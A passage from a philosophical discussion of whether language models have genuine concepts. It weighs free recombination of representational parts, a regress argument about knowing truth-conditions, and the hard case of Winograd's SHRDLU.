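A defender of language models could reply that all these accounts require too much. The sound localiser's states count as nonconceptual because they represent something but their parts can't be freely reused. If that is the only difference between nonconceptual and conceptual states, then any state that represents something and has freely reusable parts is conceptual. Anyone who adds a further condition needs to argue for it.

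The defender has a good answer to the demand that a thinker know what it is for a thought to be true. Suppose one state stands for John, another stands for being bald, and combining them produces a state that is correct only if John is bald. It is hard to say what more the thinker would need to know. If she needed a further thought about what would make the first one true, she would have to know what would make that thought true, and so on without end. At some point, knowing what it is for a thought to be true must consist in having states that work in the right way. Grzankowski's suggestion that a general ability to combine concepts is enough for generality also favours this view.

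She can also answer the objection about components. A parser's representation of a sentence's subject combines with other grammatical representations but never with what the person knows about kettles or baldness, so it fails the test of free recombination. A state that could combine with everything else a system represents would thereby be available to the whole system.

Her argument assumes that the states already stand for John and for baldness. Recombination can't give them these meanings, because a model trained on text with "left" and "right" exchanged would recombine its states exactly as well as one trained on the original text. SHRDLU is therefore a difficult case for her, since its symbols combined with everything else it represented. She could accept that SHRDLU had a few very simple concepts of simulated blocks. Or she could say that its symbols had only the meanings Winograd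 gave them, but then she would need something like Coelho Mollo and Millière's account to explain why a language model's states are different.
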